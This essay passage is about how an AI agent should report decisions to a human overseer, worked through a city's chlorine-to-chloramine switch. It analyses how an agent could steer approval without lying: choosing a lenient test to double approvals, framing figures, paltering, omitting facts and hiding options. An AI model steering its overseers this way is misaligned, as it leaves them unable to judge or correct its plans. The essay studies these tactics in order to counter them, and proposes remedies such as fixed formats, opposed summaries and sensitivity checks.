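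### Three honest reports on chloramine

Suppose the agent knows 30 facts that bear on the switch to chloramine and has room for four. It can choose the four in 27,405 ways, before it decides on their order and wording. Here are three short reports to the city manager, all of them true, with the answer each would probably get:

| Report | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| "Chlorine forms by-products in the city's water, and some of them may harm health. Chloramine forms fewer of them." | Approve |
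| "Chlorine has helped to stop the crust inside the city's old lead pipes from dissolving. Chloramine could dissolve it and put lead into the drinking water." | Refuse |
| "Chloramine would reduce by-products that may harm health, but it could also release lead from the city's old pipes. The city can lower that risk by studying the pipes first and adding orthophosphate, which coats them." | Approve, but only after the study and with orthophosphate |

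The last report is the most useful, because it contains the facts that should change the manager's decision. But it too leaves things out, including that lead in Washington stayed above the federal level for months after citywide orthophosphate treatment began. A manager who knew this might want to start the orthophosphate well before the switch.

The agent has no neutral option. If it picked one of the three reports at random, chance would decide whether the manager insisted on a pipe study. If it sent no report, the manager would probably keep chlorine, and the agent can predict that too. In practice, its predictions would be less certain, because the manager may know things about the city that the agent doesn't. But even if the agent can predict only the odds of a yes, its choice still changes those odds. The choice makes no difference only if every honest report would get the same answer.

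The agent can still choose a report for reasons other than the answer it will get, but the manager can't tell the agent's motives from the report.

### Approval 60% of the time

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that knowing how an agent chooses its reports protects an overseer less than one might expect. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the truth, but it applies equally well to an agent that wants approval.

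The agent proposes an action that is right with probability 0.3. The overseer gains 1 from a correct decision and 0 from a mistake, so they approve if the action has at least a 0.5 chance of being right. The agent doesn't yet know whether the action is right. It chooses a test and must report the result truthfully. The overseer knows which test the agent chose and why.

Without a test, the overseer always refuses. With a perfect test, they approve 30% of the time. But the agent can choose a lenient test, which every right action passes and a share $x$ of the wrong ones pass too. It recommends whatever passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recommended action is right is

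$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{recommended}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}$$

The probability that a recommended action is right is at least 0.5 as long as $x$ is no more than 3/7. An agent that wants as many approvals as possible therefore picks a test with $x$ = 3/7 and recommends the action with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The overseer knows that only 30% of the proposals are right but approves 60% of them, so half of the approvals are mistakes.

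An overseer who follows the recommendations correctly approves 30% of the proposals and correctly refuses 40%, so they are right 70% of the time, the same as if they refused everything. By the earlier measure of what a message is worth, the lenient test is therefore worth zero, while a perfect test would be worth 0.3.

The agent can steer the answer without lying. It could order a laboratory trial lasting only a few weeks, which a safe switch to chloramine would always pass and a dangerous one would sometimes pass. If chloramine passed, the agent could truthfully write that it had passed its corrosion trial. An honest agent could not recommend the switch if it already knew the switch was dangerous, so it would have to steer the answer earlier, when deciding what to find out.

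In general, if the action is right with probability $p$, the overseer approves at $t$ or above, and $p$ is below $t$, the agent can win approval with probability $p/t$. A stricter overseer is therefore harder to persuade. Matthew Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge who suffers a penalty for convicting an innocent person. If the overseer loses 2 points for a wrongful approval and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the agent's best approval rate falls to 40%. Robertson also shows that the result depends heavily on the prosecutor knowing exactly how loss-averse the judge is. An agent that designs its test for a threshold of 0.5 gets no approvals from an overseer whose threshold is 0.55, so an agent unsure of the threshold has a reason to choose a stricter test.

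An overseer who approves by default is at the other extreme. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that persuasion helps the persuader when the overseer would otherwise refuse, and would still refuse if their beliefs were slightly different. If the overseer would say yes anyway, as Claude Code's users usually did, an agent that wants only approval has no reason to run any test.

### The same numbers in different words

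The overseer in this model is a perfect reasoner. With real people, an agent can change the answer without changing the facts. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some of them read how many of 100 people would survive:

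| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| **Alive after treatment** | 90 | 100 |
| **Alive after one year** | 68 | 77 |
| **Alive after five years** | 34 | 22 |

Others read how many of every 100 patients would die, which was 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of people given the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those given the mortality figures. Experienced physicians were as susceptible to this effect as patients. Tversky and Kahneman explain that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

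Part of the effect may simply come from people misreading the mortality figures. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) repeated the experiment with 150 students of medicine, statistics and other subjects. Among those who read the survival figures, 81% chose surgery, compared with only 20% of those who read the mortality figures, a much larger difference than in the original study. But some students had treated the cumulative deaths from surgery (10, 32 and 66) as separate groups and added them up, which gives 108 deaths among 100 patients, against 101 for radiation. Surgery actually leads to fewer deaths over five years. When Macchi and Zulato listed only the new deaths in each period (10, 22 and 34 for surgery) in a further experiment, the framing effect disappeared. An overseer could misread a table of lead readings in the same way, and the agent could prevent that by choosing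 a clearer format.

Some framing effects occur without any misreading. A report could describe the same fall in Washington's trihalomethanes as 45% or as 38 parts per billion. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a study of such choices in medicine. A treatment seemed most beneficial when people read the percentage by which it reduced deaths, and least beneficial when they read the share of patients who survived. Their decisions were most accurate when they saw absolute survival, absolute mortality and the relative reduction together.

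Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression paltering. In negotiation experiments published in 2017, Todd Rogers and colleagues found that many negotiators preferred paltering to lying, and defended it by pointing out that everything they had said was true. The people they misled judged them by the false impression. Paltering could win a better deal, but it made deadlock more likely and damaged the negotiators' reputations. An honest agent, by definition, doesn't palter. But a manager who approved chloramine based on the first report and then learned about the lead would probably feel just as misled, whatever the agent had intended.

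Summaries can also mislead when their writer has no motive to deceive. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three of them did so in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a sweeping generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Those models are now old, so the rates may have changed, although the newer ones in the study tended to do worse. In a decision report, the result of a trial on one city's pipes could become a general claim that orthophosphate prevents lead contamination.

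### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide things

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an agent may do best to restrict what the human sees, even if it wants exactly what the human wants and reasons perfectly. They call an action observation-interfering if some other action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the human more information. One observation gives more information than another if the second could be produced from the first without knowing the true state of the world, as a blurred photograph can be made from a sharp one.

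In the main example, a user asks a computer which versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, are available to install. There are up to ten, and only some are compatible with the user's other software. An assistant knows which, but the user doesn't. The assistant can't send a message and can only remove versions from the list, so its best policy is to remove all the incompatible ones. If there were ten versions and three were compatible, a user picking at random from the full list would succeed 30% of the time, while a user picking from the shortened list would always succeed, even without knowing that the assistant had shortened it.

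A user who does know the assistant's rule can infer that every version still on the list is compatible. This is why Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies, to account for the fact that the human may know the rule. By that definition, there is always a best arrangement in which the assistant doesn't interfere. Knowing the rule also keeps the human's beliefs calibrated, so that events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

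The assistant also has no need to hide anything if it can send the human unlimited messages. But Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to remain in practice, because messages take time to read and people don't always understand them. An agent that leaves 26 of its 30 facts out of a decision report is in the same position as the assistant with the list.

Human error is a separate reason to hide information. In another example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual states which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary states only which is better. The model assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. After reading the manual, the user picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average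 of 3.86. After reading the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4, picks it 98% of the time, and averages 3.93. The difference is under 2% and depends on this model of error. The calculation also leaves out any harm a long report may do by being hard to understand.

In a third example, the assistant misrepresents two similar computers as different kinds to learn which kind the user prefers. An honest assistant couldn't do this, but it wouldn't need to if users could state their preferences directly.

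Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among products, where the assistant could see one attribute of some products and the human could see another. The assistant could pass on what it knew by hiding products, but the human then lost information that only they could see. The more the assistant knew privately, the stronger its incentive to hide products. Agents that know much more than their overseers may therefore do best to hide many options, even if they have no goals of their own, and they may hide one that the overseer had good reason to choose.

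### Whether informing differs from manipulating

Most people would say the assistant with the shortened list is helping its user and the agent with the lenient test is manipulating its overseer. AI safety researchers disagree about whether anyone can state the difference precisely enough to build it into an agent.

An agent can want to influence people without any malice towards them. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if an AI system's goal involves its users at any step, it has a reason by default to optimise them too. For instance, a system that carries out instructions can expect to succeed more often if its users give it easier ones. Arbital's *User maximization* traces this to how designers write the goal. If they tell a system to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions, and the system can affect those instructions, they have told it to optimise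 the user. An agent rewarded for approved plans has the same problem, because it can get more approvals either by improving its plans or by choosing what to report about them.

Forbidding manipulation would require defining it, and Stuart Armstrong, in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, doubts that a useful definition exists. A well-meaning expert has to simplify, leave out details and stress whatever helps the listener, and a clever manipulator does the same. Even requiring the whole truth doesn't separate them, because a speaker can also manipulate through the order of the facts. Armstrong concludes that the only difference may be whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. That is hard to measure, and an agent rewarded for it is again aiming at a particular state of the listener's mind.

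Even a better understanding may not be enough, because more accurate beliefs can lead to a worse decision. A commenter on the essay gives an example with two slot machines. A player believes that the first pays 1 on average and the second pays 2, but they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. The player correctly chooses the second. Someone then shows the player many true results from the second machine. The player lowers their estimate for that machine to 2/3, still believes that the first pays 1, and switches to the first, which is worse.

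Another commenter objects that by Armstrong's standard a teacher manipulates students, and that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replies that distinguishing education from indoctrination requires value judgments, but agrees that designers could ban the most extreme practices. This may be enough for many decision reports. A city can test whether its manager knows that chloramine could release lead without first defining manipulation.

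Steven Byrnes goes further in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, arguing that people's goals are partly undecided and easy to change, so there may be no fixed goal against which to judge an adviser's influence. He thinks people say someone was manipulated when they trace that person's action to somebody else's free will. But everything a person wants has earlier causes, and an agent that can predict those causes well will have little use for the idea of free choice. People also tend to call the same influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

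Max Harms, whose story about Cora and her journal appeared earlier, has proposed a stopgap that penalises the agent for any change in the human's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms concedes that this would also discourage harmless conversations about philosophy. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the penalty applies only to what people value for its own sake. A driver who hears that the road home is closed changes route but still wants to get home, whereas a series of intense stories about the suffering of pigs could change how much someone cares about pigs. Byrnes accepted that the objection may have been overstated, but said the distinction was too abstract to build into the kind of AI Byrnes works on, whose motives would resemble a person's.

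Harms's distinction helps with some forms of manipulation, but it doesn't prevent steering. The manager wants safe water throughout, and none of the three reports on chloramine changes what the manager values, yet each leads to a different answer.

Others prefer to rely on consent. Harms sees promise in a proposal to give each instruction an approved degree of influence, so that "teach me about philosophy" permits more than a request for a fact. But the agent could use the permitted influence badly, for example by making a deal with a propagandist. One of Byrnes's commenters points out that people can consent to influence, as they do in therapy. Another replies that some people who consented to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them.

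A more practical test from the same discussion is whether the outcome depends on the listener. A manipulator adapts the arguments so that every listener reaches the same conclusion, while an adviser's listeners reach different conclusions because they want different things. An agent that gets a yes from both a cautious and a daring manager should therefore arouse suspicion. But the commenter who proposed the test admits that good advice sometimes brings everyone to the same answer. For example, every sensible manager would want to keep lead out of the water.

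### Four remedies

Designers can try to limit steering without settling this dispute. Fixing the reporting rule in advance does little by itself, because the agent with the lenient test had also fixed its rule, and the overseer knew it. Who chooses the rule matters more. An overseer who could choose the test would pick the one that the fewest wrong actions pass.

A fixed format can also remove some framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people would choose consistently if they converted every description into a standard form, such as survival rates, but that they don't do this on their own. The agent could do it for them by always giving both survival and mortality, or both the percentage and the absolute change. But a standard form covers only the risks its designers thought of. Officials who trusted the federal lead rule in 2000 would probably not have included a line about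 what chlorine was doing to the pipe scale. Adding a space for "anything else that matters" would solve this, but the agent would again have to choose what to include.

Another possibility is to give the agent no stake in the answer, so that it has no reason to choose a lenient test. An agent with the same payoff as the overseer would choose the perfect test in that example, because it gains only from correct decisions. But even an agent with no preference about the answer can mislead by accident, as language models do when they generalise carelessly. Byrnes raises a deeper problem, which is that an agent can't explain something new and counterintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands. The manager who assumes that chloramine is gentle on pipes needs an agent that notices the mistake and keeps trying to correct it. A commenter suggests a compromise, in which the agent tries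 to make the listener fully understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't aim for any particular conclusion. This seems right for decision reports, but it is hard to train because understanding and conclusions are so closely linked. A manager who fully understands the lead risk, for example, will almost certainly insist on the pipe study.

With opposed summaries, one agent writes the best honest case for approval and another writes the best honest case against. This works well in the persuasion model. A lenient test leaves the overseer exactly at the threshold of 0.5, so the slightest evidence against the action leads to a refusal. The first agent then needs stronger evidence, and the second can answer with more of its own. If both can always order another test, they stop only when the tests have revealed the truth.

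Real advisers have limited time, and the overseer has to understand both of them. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* also examines models with several senders. It finds that they reveal more in some settings and less in others, and traces both effects to a single mechanism, so adding an opponent isn't a safe default. Opposed summaries also tend to reduce a decision to yes or no. The first two reports on chloramine make a good pair of opposing cases, and neither mentions orthophosphate. Letting the advisers answer each other could bring it up, but that turns the exchange into a debate, which has its own difficulties.

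The last remedy is to check whether the answer stays the same when the summary is reworded equally honestly. This follows from what Tversky and Kahneman call invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. The lung cancer question clearly fails this test. But the agent would need about 50 readers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 18% to 44% at the usual standard of statistical significance. A manager's office doesn't have 100 clerks available for this, and one reader can't judge the second wording as if they had never seen the first. For a single decision, it is more practical to put both wordings in the report, as in the medical study where people decided best when they saw all the figures.

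Rewording also doesn't change which facts the report includes. The agent could rephrase its first report on chloramine in a hundred ways, and the manager would approve every time because no version mentions lead. A better test is to add the missing facts one at a time and see whether the answer changes. The agent can use its ability to predict answers to search the 26 facts it left out for any that would change the manager's yes to a no or a "not yet", and make room for those first. Its predictions may be wrong, so it should also test the most likely candidates on a clerk or two.

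## Explaining only the difference that matters

An agent can cut most of an explanation by leaving out what the overseer already agrees with. In a contrastive explanation, the agent says why it chose one option over a particular alternative, ideally the one the overseer expected, and leaves out reasons that support both. In the earlier example, 27 hours of work involved 54 choices, and a two-minute report had room to explain eight. If the overseer would have made 48 of those choices the same way, the agent needs to explain only the other six.

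### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton begins *Making a Difference* by observing that a cause can explain an event to one person but not to another. During a famine in India, a farmer may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both are right, but they are answering different questions. The farmer is asking why there is a famine this year and not in other years, and the official is asking why there is one in India and not in other countries that also had a drought. Lipton calls the alternative in such a question the foil, and what actually happened is usually called the fact.

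According to Lipton, a good explanation of why one thing happened rather than another cites a cause of the first that has no counterpart for the second. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford didn't also invite him. Lewis went partly to see good friends, but that doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because he had good friends at both places.

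By the same rule, the by-products of chlorine don't explain why the agent wants the city to study its pipes before it switches to chloramine. They are a reason to switch, but they count just as much in favour of switching at once. What the agent should explain depends on what the manager expected:

| The manager expected to | The difference to explain |
|---|---|
| Switch at once | Chloramine may release lead from the old pipes unless orthophosphate coats them first |
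| Keep chlorine | Chlorine forms more by-products that may harm health |
| Switch now and add orthophosphate only if lead rises | In Washington, lead stayed too high for months after citywide treatment began |

Lipton argues that a contrastive explanation can be more useful than a complete one, even when a complete one is available. Someone whose car is belching black smoke could have a full list of the causes and still not know what to repair, because many of them also make the car run normally. Knowing why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more helpful. But Lipton leaves open what to cite when there are several differences and some favour the alternative. Most decisions are like this, and an honest agent should mention at least the strongest point for the option it rejected.

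### How people choose what to explain

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology about how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, but they often don't mention the alternative, called the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean "and not leave it closed?" or "and not turn on the air conditioning?" "She was hot" is a good answer to the first question but not to the second.

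People also tend to explain an event by one or two unusual causes. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they mention the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the air, because oxygen is present at every launch and everyone knows it. An agent with this habit could leave out the city's old lead pipes because, like the oxygen, they have been there all along, but the manager may not know about them.

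Miller also reports that causes explain better than statistics. A student who asks why they got 50% on an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students did. The probability still matters for a decision, so the agent should give it with the cause.

These findings describe what people do and like, not what leads to good decisions. Miller even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to make people act in a positive way, but an honest agent can't choose explanations that way.

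Philosophers disagree about how far the contrastive account extends. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes the views that all scientific explanations are contrastive, that none are, and that the dispute is only about words. An agent that needs approval doesn't have to settle this, because its overseer always has at least one alternative to approving, which is to refuse.

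### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the situation would have to change for the agent to choose differently. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, point out that people often confuse this with a contrastive explanation. The water example shows the difference:

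- **Contrastive:** the city should study its pipes before it switches, and not switch at once, because chloramine may release lead from them.
- **Counterfactual:** if the city had no lead pipes, the agent would recommend switching at once.

The contrastive explanation compares two plans for the same city, while the counterfactual one compares the real city with an imaginary one. When there are only two possible answers, the two kinds of explanation are harder to tell apart, because explaining why the answer is yes rather than no is close to explaining what would change it to no.

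Counterfactuals are especially useful to an overseer who knows something the agent doesn't. A manager who knows that the city removed its last lead pipe years ago can see from the second explanation that the agent's advice is based on a mistake.

*Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) combines an explanation of the agent's plan with advice on what the person could change to make their own plan work. For example, a robot that takes a longer route because a door is locked could explain this and add that unlocking the door would open the shorter route. Caglar compared the combination with each of its two parts alone in a test with 90 people. The three versions differed significantly only in how clear people found them and how well people could act on them.

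### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned the search for the right difference into an algorithm. It works on planning models. A planning model lists what is true at the start, what the goal is, and which actions are available. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. The algorithm has three inputs:

- the agent's model;
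- an estimate of the human's model;
- the agent's plan, which is the cheapest way to reach the goal in the agent's model.

The output is the smallest set of corrections to the human's model that makes the agent's plan the cheapest there too:

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}}\ |\mathcal{E}| \quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^H_{\mathcal{E}}) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^H_{\mathcal{E}})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of corrections, $\mathcal{M}^H_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the human's model after them, $\pi^*$ is the agent's plan, and $C$ is the cost of a plan in a model. Each correction must change one item in the human's model to match the agent's. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, the agent could persuade people with convenient falsehoods.

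In their example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A human observer doesn't see why it tucks in its arm. Their models differ in three places:

1. The robot can move only with its arm tucked in.
2. The robot can move only with its torso lowered.
3. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The algorithm first finds the best plan in the human's model. If that plan is better than the robot's, it tries single corrections to the model, then pairs, and so on until the robot's plan is the best. Here the first correction is enough. Chakraborti and colleagues call the result a minimally complete explanation, meaning the shortest one that makes the robot's plan the best in the human's model.

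Such an explanation can fail when the observer learns more. Suppose they later hear that the robot must lower its torso before it moves. If they don't know that tucking in the arm does this, they will expect a separate step, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that no further correction can undo. To find it, the algorithm works backwards from the agent's model and looks for the largest set of corrections that it can safely leave out, in any combination. For Fetch, corrections 2 and 3 together are enough.

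Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated humans, whose models they made by deleting random parts of the planner's. In a block-stacking task with ten differences, complete explanations needed two or three corrections and monotonic ones three to five. In a delivery task with five differences, both kinds needed four or five corrections, so they left out at most one. The search slows down quickly as differences are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. On the slowest block-stacking problem, the time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten.

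The shortest explanation isn't always the best. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that several explanations can tie for shortest, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether a plan has to be optimal before an agent can explain it. For systems that mix discrete steps with continuous quantities, no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case.

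### Reconciling the manager's model with the agent's

Suppose the manager wants to cut by-products without raising lead, and thinks the cheapest way is to switch to chloramine at once. The agent's plan is to study the pipes, add orthophosphate and then switch. It estimates that the manager's model needs six corrections to match its own:

| | Correction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chloramine can release lead from the old pipes unless some treatment protects them |
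| 2 | Orthophosphate protects them |
| 3 | The right dose depends on the pipes, so the study has to come first |
| 4 | The city already adjusts the water's pH to limit corrosion |
| 5 | Adjusting the pH will not protect the pipes well enough after the switch |
| 6 | Chlorine keeps the lead scale in the Pb(IV) form, which barely dissolves |

Corrections 1, 2 and 3 are the minimally complete explanation. Without the first, the manager has no reason to do anything but switch. Without the second, the manager would see no point in the orthophosphate, and without the third, no point in the study. With all three, the agent's plan is the cheapest one the manager knows of that reaches the goal.

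If an engineer tells the manager about the pH treatment, the manager may conclude that the pipes are already protected and cancel the other two steps. Adding correction 5 prevents this, so corrections 1, 2, 3 and 5 are the minimally monotonic explanation. The extra sentence is worth including because the manager will probably talk to engineers before the switch.

Neither explanation includes correction 6. Most of the eight ideas the manager needed to understand the conclusion about lead came from oxidation chemistry. The manager can now accept the plan without learning that chemistry, but has to take correction 1 on trust.

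### When the overseer's picture is coarser

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the human's model is as detailed as the agent's. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) extends the method to people whose models are less detailed. In one example, a rover on Mars heads back to its base before it observes a sandstorm, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the viewing point. The rover can answer that it needs a new battery pack. If the operator designed the rover's decision software, the rover only needs to name the pack it is carrying, because the designer knows that this pack won't last.

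The rover can explain its decision without knowing exactly how much the operator knows. It builds simpler versions of its own model by removing details. An operator who suggests going straight to the viewing point must be using a version in which that would work, so the rover can rule out the others. It then looks for the fewest details that make the suggestion fail in the simplest versions that remain. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that these details also make it fail in the more detailed versions. In a related example, the rover only has to explain that its battery must be more than 75% full to sample rock, whatever else the operator doesn't know. Finding the shortest such explanation is NP-complete, so an exact search may take too long when there are many details.

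The method assumes that the person's understanding is simpler than the agent's but not wrong. It therefore doesn't cover the manager's mistaken belief that chloramine is gentler on pipes.

### The exercise experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people learn more from an explanation that addresses their probable mistake. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. Natalie, for example, was 62, not very active, and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. The one-sided explanation covered intensity, goals and preferences. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates would do more for Natalie's flexibility.

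To predict what people would choose, the researchers trained a model on the answers of people who had worked without help. After exclusions, 628 participants remained, in five groups. Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with the support assigned to their group, and finally five more alone. The researchers adjusted the final scores for how well people had done at the start:

| Support during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, working alone |
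|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% |

Predicted choices did significantly better than one-sided explanations, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). Their advantage over no support was 0.65. Their advantage over random choices was 0.26 and only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise suited the fictional person in some way. Their advantage over the participant's own first answer, 0.18, was not significant.

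People who saw a predicted choice answered 56% of the supported questions correctly, compared with 58% for people who saw one-sided explanations. That difference wasn't significant either, though the data don't rule out a small loss in accuracy.

The final test had five questions, so eight percentage points is two fifths of a question. The test also came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The result still matters for oversight, because an overseer who learns a little from each report will need fewer explanations later, and learning could offset some of the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

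Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions, and finds that contrastive explanations of their actions are significantly shorter. In an experiment it cites on autonomous vehicles, contrastive explanations didn't improve people's understanding compared with ordinary ones, but did help them decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

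A language model may also give a reason that had nothing to do with its choice. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a simple way to check. In one case, a model said it rejected a film because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. The researchers ask again with the missing fact added, and separately with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. If the stated reason was real, the missing fact should change the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence does. An agent could run a similar test on itself before it writes to the manager, by checking whether it would still recommend orthophosphate if the records showed no lead pipes. Even an honest agent has reason to run this test, because it can be wrong about why it made a choice.

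### When the agent explains the wrong difference

Model reconciliation requires an estimate of what the human believes, which may be wrong. If the agent wrongly assumes that the manager knows about the lead, it will leave out correction 1, and the manager will see a plan with two expensive steps that seem pointless. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers it unrealistic to assume that a robot knows its user's model. Its method uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, where the user's model differs from the robot's. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes another approach, which is to write an explanation that works for several possible users. This makes the explanation longer, but an unnecessary correction adds only perhaps 20 words, while a missing one can lead to the wrong decision, so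 the agent should include a correction whenever it is unsure whether the human needs it.

The agent can also ask the manager for the foil. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the human supplies it by adding a condition to the planning problem, such as "switch this year", and can see the resulting plan. But in the exercise experiment, people who had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than those who saw a predicted choice, and they learned no more. For a single decision about a city's water, the agent should probably ask anyway, because a model of the average person may fit this manager badly.

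A foil can also hide a third option. The AI in the exercise experiment was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and in those cases the foil was wrong too. People who saw a predicted foil accepted the wrong suggestion 58% of the time, as often as those who read one-sided explanations. Buçinca and colleagues think participants compared two poor options and picked the better one. The wrong suggestion was also the answer untrained people were most likely to give, so some participants would have chosen it without help.

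The manager could make the same mistake. The agent's plan looks careful compared with switching at once, so the manager may never ask whether the city should replace its lead pipes first. An agent that chooses a weak foil can steer the answer without meaning to. The report should therefore mention both doing nothing and the best option that neither side has proposed.

Most seriously, the overseer may not know there is a danger to ask about. Suppose the agent had judged the lead risk to be small and recommended switching at once. The manager already favours that plan, so the agent doesn't need to correct anything, and the manager approves without hearing about lead. Yet the manager might have refused even a small risk of lead. The agent should therefore always state the worst realistic outcome, even if it expects the overseer to agree with the plan.

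That rule doesn't help when the agent and the overseer share the same mistake, as they would have in 2000 if both had trusted the federal lead rule.

### A decision report for the city manager

Before writing the report, the agent asks the manager, "What would you do about the by-products?" The manager replies that they would switch to chloramine now. The agent sends the report below, which is about 200 words long and takes about a minute to read. The dates, the costs and the details of the city's pipes are invented.

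| Report | Why the line is there |
|---|---|
| "Decision needed by June 1: should the city study its lead pipes? If the results are good, it would then add orthophosphate to the water and replace chlorine with chloramine." | The manager learns first what to decide. All three steps appear together because the switch is safe only with the other two. |
| "You suggested switching at once. But chlorine has helped to keep lead in the city's old pipes from dissolving. Chloramine is milder, yet it may release that lead into the drinking water." | This answers the manager's own foil. It makes correction 1 and warns against the natural belief that a milder chemical is gentler on pipes. |
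| "Orthophosphate coats the pipes, and the study will show how much the city needs." | Corrections 2 and 3 give each extra step a purpose. |
| "The city already adjusts the water's pH to limit corrosion, but this will probably not be enough after the switch." | Corrections 4 and 5 keep the explanation valid if an engineer mentions the pH treatment later. |
| "Keeping chlorine would avoid the new lead risk but not the by-products, which may harm health. Replacing the lead pipes first would remove the main source of lead but take about ten years." | The manager sees two options besides the agent's plan and their own, with the main advantage of each. |
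| "In the worst case, people could drink too much lead for years. After Washington, D.C. switched in 2000, lead repeatedly exceeded the federal level until the end of 2004." | The danger appears whether or not it changes the answer. A real case gives the manager a cause and a scale. |
| "The pipe records date from 1998. If the city has replaced its lead pipes since then, it may not need orthophosphate. Do you know of any replacements?" | The counterfactual shows what the advice depends on, and the question asks for something the manager may know and the agent doesn't. |
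| "A yes starts only the study, which takes nine months and costs $200,000. The switch will need a second approval." | The manager doesn't commit the city to a step that is hard to undo before the results are in. |

The report doesn't mention oxidation or the two forms of lead. A chemist advising the manager would want both, so the agent should attach them separately. The line about pH is the weakest, because "probably" is based on the agent's own forecast, which the manager can't check from the report.

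## What approval must rest on: understanding, trust or checks

Suppose the city manager reads the one-minute report and replies "yes" without learning any chemistry. The value of that approval depends on what the city needs it for.

### What a yes can do

An overseer's approval can authorise an act. The agent may not spend $200,000 of the city's money on a pipe study until someone with the authority allows it. Approval can also be evidence that the act is good, if the overseer approves good plans more often than bad ones. And it can establish who is responsible if the decision goes wrong.

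| A yes that | needs an overseer who |
|---|---|
| **authorises** | has the authority, knows what they are allowing and knows they can refuse |
| **adds information** | answers differently when the plan is bad |
| **assigns responsibility** | had a fair chance to learn of the danger and the power to stop the plan |

The right to approve a plan is separate from the ability to judge it. A manager who approves everything has that right, but the approvals give no information about which plans are good, while a chemist from another city might spot most of the bad plans without having the right to approve any.

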